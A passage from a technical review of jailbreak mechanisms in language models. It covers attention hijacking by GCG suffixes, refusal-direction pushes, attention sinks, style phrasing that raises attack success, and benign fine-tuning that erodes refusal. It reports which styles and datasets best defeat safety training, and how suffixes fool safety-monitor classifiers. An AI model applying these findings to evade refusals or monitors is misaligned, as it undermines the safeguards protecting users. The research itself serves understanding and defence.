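| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.14 | 84.41 |

The defense helps, but it is weak evidence that lost attention to the request causes jailbreaks, because sharpening needn't restore that attention. Suppose a suffix token scores 1 point higher than a request token. It normally gets *e*, or about 2.7, times as much weight. With *T* = 0.5 the ratio becomes *e*², or about 7.4, so the request gets even less attention relative to the suffix. Hu and colleagues recognize this possibility and suggest that the model may then ignore the request altogether and fail to produce a harmful answer that addresses it. In that case, the attack fails because the suffix dominates too much. Hijacking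 suppression is the cleaner test because it acts directly on the strong contributions.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test hijacking suppression as a defense against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker could search for a suffix with the defense switched on, and might find one that spreads its influence over many moderate contributions, few of which would fall in the top 1%.

Hu and colleagues did test Attention Sharpening this way, by letting GCG search against the defended models. GCG's success rate, averaged over the four models, was 42% without the defense, 34% at *T* = 0.4 and 23% at *T* = 0.2. The rate fell most on models that were easy to attack without the defense. It dropped from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The stronger setting also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. GCG relies on gradients, which become less informative when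 attention is sharply concentrated, so some of the improvement may come from making the search harder rather than the model safer. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish these two explanations.

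## Statistics over thousands of suffixes

If suffixes jailbreak a model by hijacking its attention, the suffixes that hijack most strongly should work on the most requests. Testing this requires comparing many suffixes, so blocking or copying attention in individual prompts isn't enough. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the universality and hijacking strength of hundreds of suffixes. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and looked for properties that predict when a suffix will transfer to a new request.

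### Optimized for one request, effective on hundreds

Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and tried each on 741 harmful instructions. Although GCG had optimized each suffix on a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This may be because whatever makes a suffix universal also helps on the original request.

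The researchers measured hijacking by the dominance score, the suffix's share of what the template tokens take in through attention. Across 350 suffixes, this score at layer 20 correlated with universality at 0.55 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5 the correlation was 0.62.

The correlation between a suffix's universality and its hijacking score persisted when the researchers looked only at attacks that the model had refused. This suggests that universal suffixes don't have higher average scores merely because they succeed more often, as they would if the score rose whenever the model was about to comply. A universal suffix tends to hijack attention even on the requests where it fails, so hijacking seems to be a property of the suffix, but strong hijacking doesn't guarantee a jailbreak.

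With a correlation of 0.55, a linear relation with hijacking accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Sampling error can't explain much of the rest, since 741 instructions are enough to measure a true rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes but not what it contributes. Two suffixes could each supply 70% of what a template token takes in, with one moving the model toward a numbered list and the other toward an apology.

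One weakness of the sample is that its suffixes may not be independent. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 runs of GCG, because the researchers included intermediate versions from each run, and two versions from the same run may share many tokens. The reported interval is about what the standard formula gives for 350 independent suffixes. If the 350 were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 0.40 to 0.67, still clearly above zero.

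Intermediate versions could also inflate the correlation. Hu and colleagues found that attention to the request falls as GCG searches, and a suffix presumably works on more requests as the search continues. Some of the correlation may then reflect only how long GCG had been running. Ben-Tov and colleagues have better evidence for a causal link, because they encouraged hijacking during optimization and got more universal suffixes.

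### Movement along and across the refusal direction

Ball and colleagues measured the model's activations rather than its attention. They ran GCG 100 times from different random starting points on each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests GCG had not optimized it for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

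Let **a** be the activation at the end of the user's message for a request alone, **a**′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, and **r** the refusal direction. The suffix push is the drop in the component along **r**:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

The orthogonal shift is the size of the remaining change, once the part along **r** has gone:

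$$\delta^{\perp} = \big\lVert (\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}')) - (\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a})) \big\rVert, \qquad \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}$$

The third quantity, refusal connectivity, depends only on the request. It is **a** · **r**, the strength of the refusal signal before anyone adds a suffix.

As an invented example with two-number vectors, let **r** = (1, 0), **a** = (6, 2) and **a**′ = (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 6. The suffix lowers the first number from 6 to 2, so the push is 4, and it raises the second from 2 to 5, so the orthogonal shift is 3.

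The push and the orthogonal shift don't separate a direct attack on refusal from the harmless style in the dominant-feature idea. A style that crowds out refusal would also reduce the refusal signal and so produce a push. The orthogonal shift is only a length, so a move toward numbered lists and an equally large move toward French would give the same value. It therefore can't be used to tell whether successful suffixes share a style.

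### Which suffixes succeed on which requests

To predict success, Ball and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression. For a single property *x* it has roughly this form:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta x + u_{\text{request}} + w_{\text{suffix}}$$

*P* is the probability that the suffix jailbreaks the model on that request. The terms *u* and *w* account for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger for reasons that *x* doesn't capture. A further term groups suffixes by the request GCG optimized them on. The coefficient β is the effect of raising *x* by one standard deviation. For the push on Qwen it is 2.59, which multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>2.59</sup>, or about 13. A 1% chance of success would become about 12%.

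They fitted a regression on each property alone, then a joint regression on all three and their pairwise products. The table gives the coefficients and the share of variance the joint regression explained.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
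| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Variance explained by these properties | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variance explained with request and suffix terms | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

With 990,000 pairs, even Vicuna's coefficient of 0.08 for the orthogonal shift is statistically significant, so the size of a coefficient matters more than its significance. The push has a large positive coefficient in every model. The orthogonal shift looks important when analyzed alone, but its coefficient is much smaller when both are included, and is negative for two models. This could happen if suffixes that produce a large push also tend to produce a large orthogonal shift, so that the orthogonal shift alone partly measures the push. The result is evidence against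 the view that any large disturbance is enough to jailbreak a model. It is weaker evidence against a dominant style, because averaging over helpful and unhelpful styles could also give a small coefficient of either sign.

Refusal connectivity shows the opposite pattern. Alone, it has no significant effect except on Vicuna, but in the joint regression it has a strong negative effect on every model except Llama 3.2. A little algebra suggests why. The refusal signal that remains after adding the suffix is the starting signal minus the push. If success depended only on what remains, with some strength *k*, the regression would become

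$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 - k\,(\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{r}) = \beta_0 - k\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r}) + k\,\Delta^{\text{push}}$$

with a negative coefficient for connectivity and a positive one for the push, as in the table. A request that starts with a strong refusal signal also has further to fall. It may therefore tend to receive a larger push, which would hide the effect of connectivity until the regression includes both. Vicuna's very large coefficient fits as well, because its requests differ most in connectivity and each coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation.

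On this reading, much of the regression restates the finding that the refusal direction controls refusal. A jailbreak succeeds when little of the refusal signal is left just before the answer. This is useful because suffixes could have worked without weakening the signal. However, the push is so close to the outcome that a high explained variance is not surprising, and the regression doesn't explain how a string of odd tokens produces the push.

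The explained variance also differs greatly between models. On Llama 3.2, the measured properties account for only 19%. Adding the request and suffix terms raises this to 66%, but those terms only reflect that some requests succeed more easily and some suffixes are stronger.

Ball and colleagues also tried to change transfer by changing these properties, with modest results. They had Vicuna reword each request ten times and found that versions with a stronger refusal signal were harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They then altered GCG's objective to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and two settings lowered it. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, an increase from 29 successes to 53. Each setting had 100 suffixes, each tested on 20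 requests, so a few unusually strong suffixes could account for the increase. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also makes both interventions look more effective than they are.

The push also helped to predict transfer between models. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the coefficient was 1.34 for the push and −1.26 for refusal connectivity. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, so few attacks succeeded that no property had a significant effect. Suffixes thus transferred better from the model that was harder to jailbreak to the easier one, which makes sense if a suffix strong enough for Llama 3.2 is more than strong enough for Qwen.

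### Similar requests matter surprisingly little

A suffix optimized on a request about hacking might work best on other requests about hacking. To test this, Ball and colleagues measured how similar the request used to optimize each suffix was to the request they tried it on. They computed the cosine between embeddings of the two requests, taken either from the attacked model's own activations or from a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

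More similar requests shared suffixes more often, but the effect was small. When similarity was measured with the attacked model's activations, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9 on Qwen and Llama 2, 1.3 on Llama 3.2 and 1.06 on Vicuna. When it was measured with the separate model, the multiplier was at most about 1.25. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance. Adding it to the joint regression barely helped. On Qwen, for example, the explained variance rose from 68.8% to 69.3%.

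The attacked model's activations may have predicted transfer better because they reflect more than a request's meaning. Two requests can have similar activations because the model is about equally inclined to refuse both.

The small effect of similarity is good evidence that a suffix doesn't work mainly by fitting the subject of the request. The dominant-feature idea requires this, since a numbered list suits a request about hacking as well as one about fraud. But a push against refusal unrelated to style would also work regardless of subject. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and colleagues measured whether their suffixes carry response features, so their statistics can't separate the two explanations. Human ratings of how strongly each suffix changes the style of harmless answers would help separate them if the ratings predicted universality among suffixes with similar hijacking and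 push.

### How hijacked attention becomes a weaker refusal signal

Hijacking and the push may be two stages of one process. Consider an attention head that writes to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Its contribution along that direction is a weighted sum over the parts of the prompt:

$$\mathbf{y}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \alpha_{\text{request}}\,g_{\text{request}} + \alpha_{\text{suffix}}\,g_{\text{suffix}} + \alpha_{\text{rest}}\,g_{\text{rest}}$$

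Each α is the share of attention that one part receives, and each *g* is the refusal signal the head would write if it attended only to that part. Suppose *g* is 5 for the harmful request and 0 for everything else. If the suffix reduces the request's share of attention from 0.6 to 0.2, the head's refusal signal falls from 3 to 1, even though the suffix contributes nothing. If the suffix instead had a *g* of −1 and received half of the attention, with the request still at 0.2, the signal would fall to 0.5. A suffix can therefore produce a push by drawing attention away from the request, by adding a negative signal of its own, or both.

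Arditi and colleagues had already seen both hijacking and the push in a small experiment in 2024. They took one adversarial suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction once alone, once with the adversarial suffix, and once with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when they added the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

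They then identified the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. The comparison with random suffixes shows that adding text doesn't fully explain the change. The result fits displacement, but the suffix may also contribute directly against refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from one suffix on one small model. Larger studies make it more credible, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found hijacking across many suffixes, as Ball and colleagues did for the push against refusal.

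Arditi and colleagues note that their result contrasts with earlier work led by Andy Zou, in which adversarial suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it, as happened in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* attributes the large influence of a few tokens to attention sinks. These arise because a head has to put its attention somewhere, even when no earlier token is relevant to what it computes. Models commonly put the surplus on a few tokens, such as the first token of the text, punctuation or chat-template tokens. An ordinary sink can receive a large attention weight while adding very little to the residual stream.

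Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. When the researchers amplified the influence of these sinks, attack success rose by up to 276%, and when they weakened it, success fell by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a rise of 276% would take a success rate from 20% to about 75%, and a fall of 84% would take it from 60% to about 10%. Because the researchers changed the sinks' influence directly, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. They also found that the sink tokens alter the residual stream along the refusal direction, and that these changes build up from layer to layer until little alignment with refusal remains. The sinks therefore divert attention from the request and also help push the residual stream away from refusal.

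Sinks normally appear near the start of a prompt, so one forming near the end is unusual. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model, work when the trigger is at the start, where it coincides with the existing sinks, but fail when it is in the middle or at the end. GCG doesn't train the model, so an adversarial suffix has to attract attention through its choice of tokens.

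The link between attention and success also depends on where the adversarial text is placed. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that when GCG's tokens come before the request, attention in most layers stays mainly on the request even though the jailbreak succeeds. Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change how the model represents the request, because the request's tokens come after it and can attend to it. Hijacking at the end of the prompt may therefore explain how suffixes work without being necessary for every attack that GCG finds.

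### One mechanism or many?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether all jailbreaks weaken refusal in the same way, as the evidence so far might suggest, using a much wider range of attacks. They put 300 harmful requests into 35 attack styles, including role-play, invented dialogues and altered spelling. Together with the original requests, this gave 10,800 prompts, which they ran on five open models.

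For each model, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether the jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning they used a single direction, and others were small neural networks. On attack styles that appeared in the training data, the probes were 70% to 89% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the activations contain a signal of success before the model writes anything.

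Kirch and colleagues then left one attack style out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful styles. Average accuracy was only 41% to 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe, but 74% to 79% on Mistral. They concluded that different kinds of jailbreak rely on different features.

Low accuracy doesn't quite prove this. A probe uses a threshold to separate success from failure, and the attack styles had very different success rates. A probe could rank the prompts in an unfamiliar style correctly but still score badly because its threshold was wrong for that style, even though the same feature was at work. A measure of ranking would show how often this happened. Kirch and colleagues allow that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect.

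They also argued that the features are non-linear, so that no single direction captures them. The main evidence came from using the probes to alter activations, since linear and non-linear probes were about equally accurate on familiar styles. Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests on average. Changes guided by a linear probe raised this to 28%, and changes guided by one type of neural network raised it to 41%. The same two methods could also lower compliance, to 15% and 5% respectively.

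This may overstate the case for non-linear features. The linear method adds the same vector everywhere, while the non-linear one recomputes the change for each activation and repeats it several times. The non-linear method's advantage could come partly from this flexibility.

The result has limited relevance to adversarial suffixes, because most of the 35 styles are templates that people wrote and at most one is GCG. GCG suffixes could share a mechanism even if role-play and altered spelling depend on quite different features. Different families of jailbreak could also have a common effect on attention. Hu and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak reduce attention to the request, but the text that receives attention instead could influence the model differently in each case.

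*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* provides some evidence that separate GCG attacks converge. In four classifiers that screen text for safety, independently optimized suffixes relied on the same small set of neurons. The signal that fooled the classifiers formed first in the early layers at the suffix's own tokens, in the component that processes each position separately, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text. A dominance score measures only what attention delivers, so it would miss the first stage, which may be one reason hijacking strength predicts universality only moderately. But a chat model may not have the same two stages, because these classifiers belong to the BERT family, in which every token can attend to every other, and they label text instead of answering it.

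## Style wording in harmful requests: a survey of 36 models

If a strong harmless feature can outweigh a harmful request, asking for a style should weaken refusal at least a little, even without an optimized string. Many requests in the standard test sets already contain such wording. In "Create a list of chemical warfare agents", for example, "Create a list" specifies the format and the rest is the content. Mistral-Nemo, an open model from 2024, refuses the content phrase alone but complies with the whole sentence.

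The example comes from *When Style Breaks Safety*, which Yuxin Xiao and four colleagues at MIT presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They measured how much style phrases matter across 36 models and called the difference ASR inflation:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{style phrase} + \text{intent}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{intent alone})$$

### Higher success rates in 32 models

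Xiao and colleagues collected harmful requests from seven test sets, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT. GPT-4o cut each request down to its core intent, using only words that were already there, and a second model checked the result against the original. The researchers dropped the 4% of requests that GPT-4o hadn't changed and kept the other 2,134, each in an original and a shortened version. They gave both versions to 35 open models and GPT-4o-mini, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

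The full requests succeeded more often in 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models showed the largest increases, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. Gemma and Llama showed smaller increases and, in some cases, decreases. The three DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Their increases were larger than those of both parent families, which suggests that later training matters more than the underlying network.

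A paired t-test gave *p* = 0.0002, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although models from the same family aren't fully independent. The *p*-value doesn't measure the size of the increase, and the paper plots the increase for each model without stating an average. If the test compared the 36 pairs of success rates, this *p*-value implies that the average increase was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the increases across models. That is fairly consistent, but it could still be only a few percentage points. On XSTest, one of the seven sets, the average increase must have been small, because even the full requests succeeded only 3% of the time on average.

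### What else disappears with the style phrase

Shortening a request can lower its success rate for reasons unrelated to style. "Chemical warfare agents" is no longer a request, so a model might define the term or ask what the user wants. A judge would rightly count neither response as a jailbreak.

Other cuts remove content. In one of the examples the researchers gave GPT-4o, a question about how to plagiarize without getting caught becomes "Plagiarize academic work." The part about not getting caught is content, not style, and it's unclear how a chatbot should respond to the command that remains.

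That cut also turned a question into a command, and models treat the two differently. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into eight grammatical forms. Gemma-2-2B refused all 100 when they were phrased as commands, but complied with 10 to 17 when they were phrased as questions, depending on tense and voice. So the attack success rate would probably have fallen wherever GPT-4o turned a question into a command, even if style made no difference.

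The effect of bare noun phrases on ASR is harder to predict. Gemma-2-2B complied with 21 of the requests when Klerings and colleagues replaced their verbs with nouns, so removing the command form can also raise ASR. But those versions still conveyed the whole instruction, which "chemical warfare agents" does not.

The length of the removed phrase correlated with inflation at only 0.129 across requests, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Longer cuts should have a larger effect if lost content is the main cause of the inflation, so this is mild evidence that it isn't. However, removing even a phrase as short as "how to" can change a request completely.

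Rewording alone doesn't consistently raise or lower success rates. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases, translations and indirect versions of 370 harmful requests on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6 of 20 comparisons with the original wording were significant, and most of those showed a lower rate of harmful answers. Rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the steady increase in the survey, but the cause could be the lost content or grammar as easily as the style.

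Results for individual requests were much less stable than the averages. Between 5% and 13% of requests that got a safe answer in their original wording got a harmful one in at least one other version. A single striking pair, like the one from Mistral-Nemo, is therefore weak evidence about style.

### Adding styles to the same 50 intents

Xiao and colleagues also ran a control that adds style instead of removing it. They prepared 50 harmful intents by hand, attached six standard phrases to each, such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to", and tested all 36 models again.

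| Requested style | Average change in ASR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

This partly answers the objection. The content stays the same, and the phrases are fixed in advance. Each of the six phrases is a complete instruction, so if restoring a proper request were enough to raise ASR, they should all have raised it by similar amounts. The large differences between styles must have another source.

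However, the control gives little support to the paper's main example. With 50 intents, 1.5 points is less than one extra success per model, which could easily be chance. The direction was also less consistent than in the survey. Shakespearean English raised ASR in 31 models, the news story in 23, code in 20, the poem in 19 and the legal document in 16. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, about 18 would go up, or fewer if some did not change. The contrast with 32 out of 36 in the survey suggests that part of the inflation there comes from what GPT-4o removed along with the style.

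The added phrases can also change the task. "Write a news story to" calls for a piece of writing about the harmful subject, which a model may be more likely to produce than instructions. To isolate the effect of style, one could compare each phrase with an equally complete but neutral one, such as "Give an answer to", and have judges rate whether the answers would help someone do harm.

The researchers repeated the main survey with two other judges, Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, and found similar trends, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. The two judges' agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was 0.767 and 0.858, respectively. But all three judges scored answers to the same shortened requests, so their agreement can't show whether shortening changed more than the style.

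### Models that attend more to style words

To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers measured attention before the answer begins. For each request, they took the attention *A<sub>j</sub>* to each token, aggregated over all heads and layers, and compared the average for the style tokens *S* with the average for the intent tokens *M*:

$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} A_j - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} A_j$$

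Models with a higher average *D* tended to show more inflation. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures, was 0.456 (*p* = 0.006) across the 35 open models. The dominant-feature idea would predict this pattern, which resembles the link Ben-Tov and colleagues found between hijacking and universality.

This evidence is weaker than theirs, though, because *D* uses only attention weights, and style phrases often open a request, where attention sinks are common. The correlation may also reflect differences between families, since Mistral models generally scored highest on both measures and Gemma models scored low on both. Something else about how Mistral trained its models could produce both results. It would help to test whether the correlation holds within each family, and whether a model refuses again when its attention to the style words is reduced.

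The correlation was absent on two test sets. On XSTest, success rates were so low that there was little inflation. On MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests, the attention difference hardly varied between models. Neither exception is strong evidence against the idea. Inflation did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

### Overlap with OLMo's training data

The other correlate is how common a style phrase's wording is in the data used for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The effect might come from this data. Xiao and colleagues counted how often the bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) in each style phrase occur in OLMo's instruction-tuning data, which its developers publish. Bigrams from phrases that had inflated ASR were significantly more common than bigrams from phrases in requests where the jailbreak still failed.

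Most of the instruction-tuning data is harmless, and its example answers do what the user asks. A model trained on many examples of "create a list of" followed by a helpful answer could learn to comply in response to the phrase itself. The weakness would then come from benign data, like the jailbreaking suffixes that Zhao and colleagues extracted from benign answers.

But common phrases are common nearly everywhere, including in the much larger set of text from which the model first learned language. The successful requests may also differ from the failed ones in other ways. For example, a mild request might both use everyday wording and be easier to jailbreak.

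Familiar wording doesn't always favor compliance, either. Klerings and colleagues found that commands made up 87% of the prompts in the first stage of Olmo 3's instruction tuning and 73% in Tulu 3's, yet both models refused harmful commands more often than harmful conditional requests. What should matter is how much more often a wording *w* occurs with compliance than with refusal. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

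$$\frac{P(\text{comply} \mid w)}{P(\text{refuse} \mid w)} = \frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} \times \frac{P(w \mid \text{comply})}{P(w \mid \text{refuse})}$$

Suppose a list phrase appears in 2% of the examples where the model should comply and 0.5% of those where it should refuse. The phrase then multiplies the odds of compliance by 4. If commands make up 80% of the compliance examples and 95% of the refusal examples, a command multiplies the odds by about 0.84, even though commands are far more common than the list phrase. Bigram counts over the whole dataset mostly reflect the compliance examples, so they can't show which wording raises the odds of compliance and which lowers them.

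The strong effect of Shakespearean English is also hard to explain by frequency, because requests for it are presumably much rarer in training data than requests for lists. It may work because safety training contains almost no refusals in that style. The cause would still lie in the training data, but it would be a gap in the safety examples rather than an excess of harmless ones.

Klerings and colleagues have causal evidence that such gaps matter. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model twice, once with safety examples phrased only as commands and once with examples in a mixture of grammatical forms. When each model was given ten tries at every harmful request, 85% of requests in conditional form succeeded at least once after commands-only training, compared with 8% after mixed training. For requests phrased as commands, the rate rose from 0% to 23%. The experiment varied the grammar of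 the safety data and did not vary style or the harmless data. Xiao and colleagues tested their own explanation more directly by fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a single style.

### Weaker than a suffix, but readable

An optimized suffix has a far larger effect than a plain request for the same format. Zhao and colleagues' list suffix raised the jailbreak success rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 67.8%, while simply asking for a list added 1.5 points on average. Llama models were among the least affected in the main survey. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that plain formatting requests don't hijack attention.

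The styles also rank differently. Asking for a poem had more effect than asking for a list, whereas the poetry suffix hardly ever jailbroke Llama 2. If each style had a fixed power to suppress refusal, the order should have been the same. Position may be one reason for the difference. "Write a poem to" comes before the harmful intent, so the model can process the intent as the subject of a poem from the start, but a suffix comes too late for that. Putting the request itself into verse seems to have more effect than either, though Bisconti and colleagues tested that on different models.

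Wording effects also tend to be small compared with the effect of harm itself. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that varied the harmfulness of requests separately from their use of alarming words. A Qwen model refused every harmful request with or without those words. In another test, where refusals were less uniform, removing the words lowered refusal of harmful requests from 66% to 59%. This makes a modest average effect of style more plausible than a large one, though the tests varied alarming words rather than response style.

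Style phrases are weaker than adversarial suffixes, but they are ordinary language. A user can type one without intending a jailbreak, and a filter that looks for gibberish won't detect it.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the survey on models released in 2026. The newest of the 36 date from early 2025, and GPT-4o-mini is the only one that isn't open. The effect didn't correlate with release date, which gives some reason to expect it to persist, but models may have improved since then.

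Two related studies include somewhat newer models. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in tones such as fear and curiosity. Success rates rose by up to 30 points even on larger open models like Qwen2.5-14B, and by less on GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. Klerings and colleagues tested 16 models, including Olmo 3 from late 2025. The conditional form was the most effective on every model, raising the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries by 15 to 71 points over a plain command. Both studies show that refusal still depends on how the user words the request, but neither varied the format or style of the answer.

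*ASCII Attack* (2026) presents harmful requests as art criticism. Across 11 open models, this raised the rate of harmful answers by 7.8 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on which of five judges scored them. But three other classifiers found no clear increase, and one of them found a clear decrease. The art-criticism prompts also contained extra information, and the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the framing.

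## Fine-tuning on harmless data with a strong style

A developer can train a style into a model instead of adding a suffix to each prompt. If the dominant-feature idea is right, a model trained on harmless answers in a strong style should refuse less even without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, and Xiao and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B.

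### Harmless data that weakens refusal

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small number of openly harmful examples removed most of their safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also made the models refuse less, though by a smaller amount. The researchers suggested two possible explanations, neither of which involves style: the models might be forgetting their earlier training, or training a model to be more helpful might work against harmlessness.

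He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safety when used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and then gave it AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, all of which it had refused before fine-tuning. The table gives the average of five training runs.

| 100 training examples | ASR |
|---|---|
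| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca math questions | 56.3% |
| Random examples with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca examples whose representations most resemble those of harmful ones | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

Fine-tuning on the harmless examples in the fifth row damaged the model's safety at least as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful ones. The top selected examples were all lists or bullet points.

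The rewritten answers are the best evidence that format matters, because the attack success rate roughly quadrupled when the prompts stayed the same and the layout of the answers changed, sometimes by little more than a number at the start. The math result shows that harmless data other than lists can also have this effect.

### Five datasets and five models

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on five datasets of 1,000 harmless pairs. Two were the Structure and Poem sets from which they had extracted suffixes, two had the styles of their BASIC and repetition suffixes, and the fifth was a random sample of Alpaca with no special style. None of the models gave a harmful answer before fine-tuning. The table shows the ASR afterwards.

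| Training data | Llama 2 | Llama3-guard | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poem | 14.2% | 12.3% | 0.09% (?) | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Structure | 80.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repetition | 89.0% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| BASIC | 52.3% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

(The 0.09% is probably a misprint. If the researchers used the same 520 requests as in their other experiments, a single success would be 0.19%.)

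The random sample shows how much damage fine-tuning on any harmless data does. On GPT-4o it did almost none, so nearly all of the 99.2% must come from something particular to the BASIC set. The answers also averaged 4.78 out of 5 for harmfulness, so the model was doing more than failing to refuse. On Llama 2, random data accounts for perhaps a quarter of the damage from the Structure set.

The random sample isn't a perfect control, because its answers differ from the others in more than style. For example, Llama 2 wrote the Structure and Poem answers but not the original Alpaca ones. The Poem set is a better comparison for the Structure set, since the same model wrote both and both have a strong style. On GPT-4o, the Poem set led to a success rate of 4.9%, compared with 72.7% for the Structure set. A strong style is therefore not enough to break refusal, and the particular style matters.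 The suffixes showed the same contrast on Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues' results don't really support their suggestion that the BASIC and repetition sets are especially damaging because the styles came from suffixes extracted from harmful data. Averaged over the five models, the ASR was 85% for Structure, 81% for repetition and 87% for BASIC, so Structure, which is based on a plain formatting instruction, did about as much damage as the other two. Structure is also easier to interpret, because answers shaped by a jailbreaking suffix might contain more than the visible style.

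The three damaging styles may also have numbering in common. BASIC programs have numbered lines, and the example of a repetitive answer printed by Zhao and colleagues contains a numbered list. If numbering is typical of the repetition set, the experiment may have tested the same damaging feature three times. The test would have been more informative with another strong style, besides verse, that had no numbering or steps.

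### How stable are these success rates?

Zhao and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model and dataset, with no range over repeated training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such figures can vary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning made both models more harmful every time. But in the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in their seed produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

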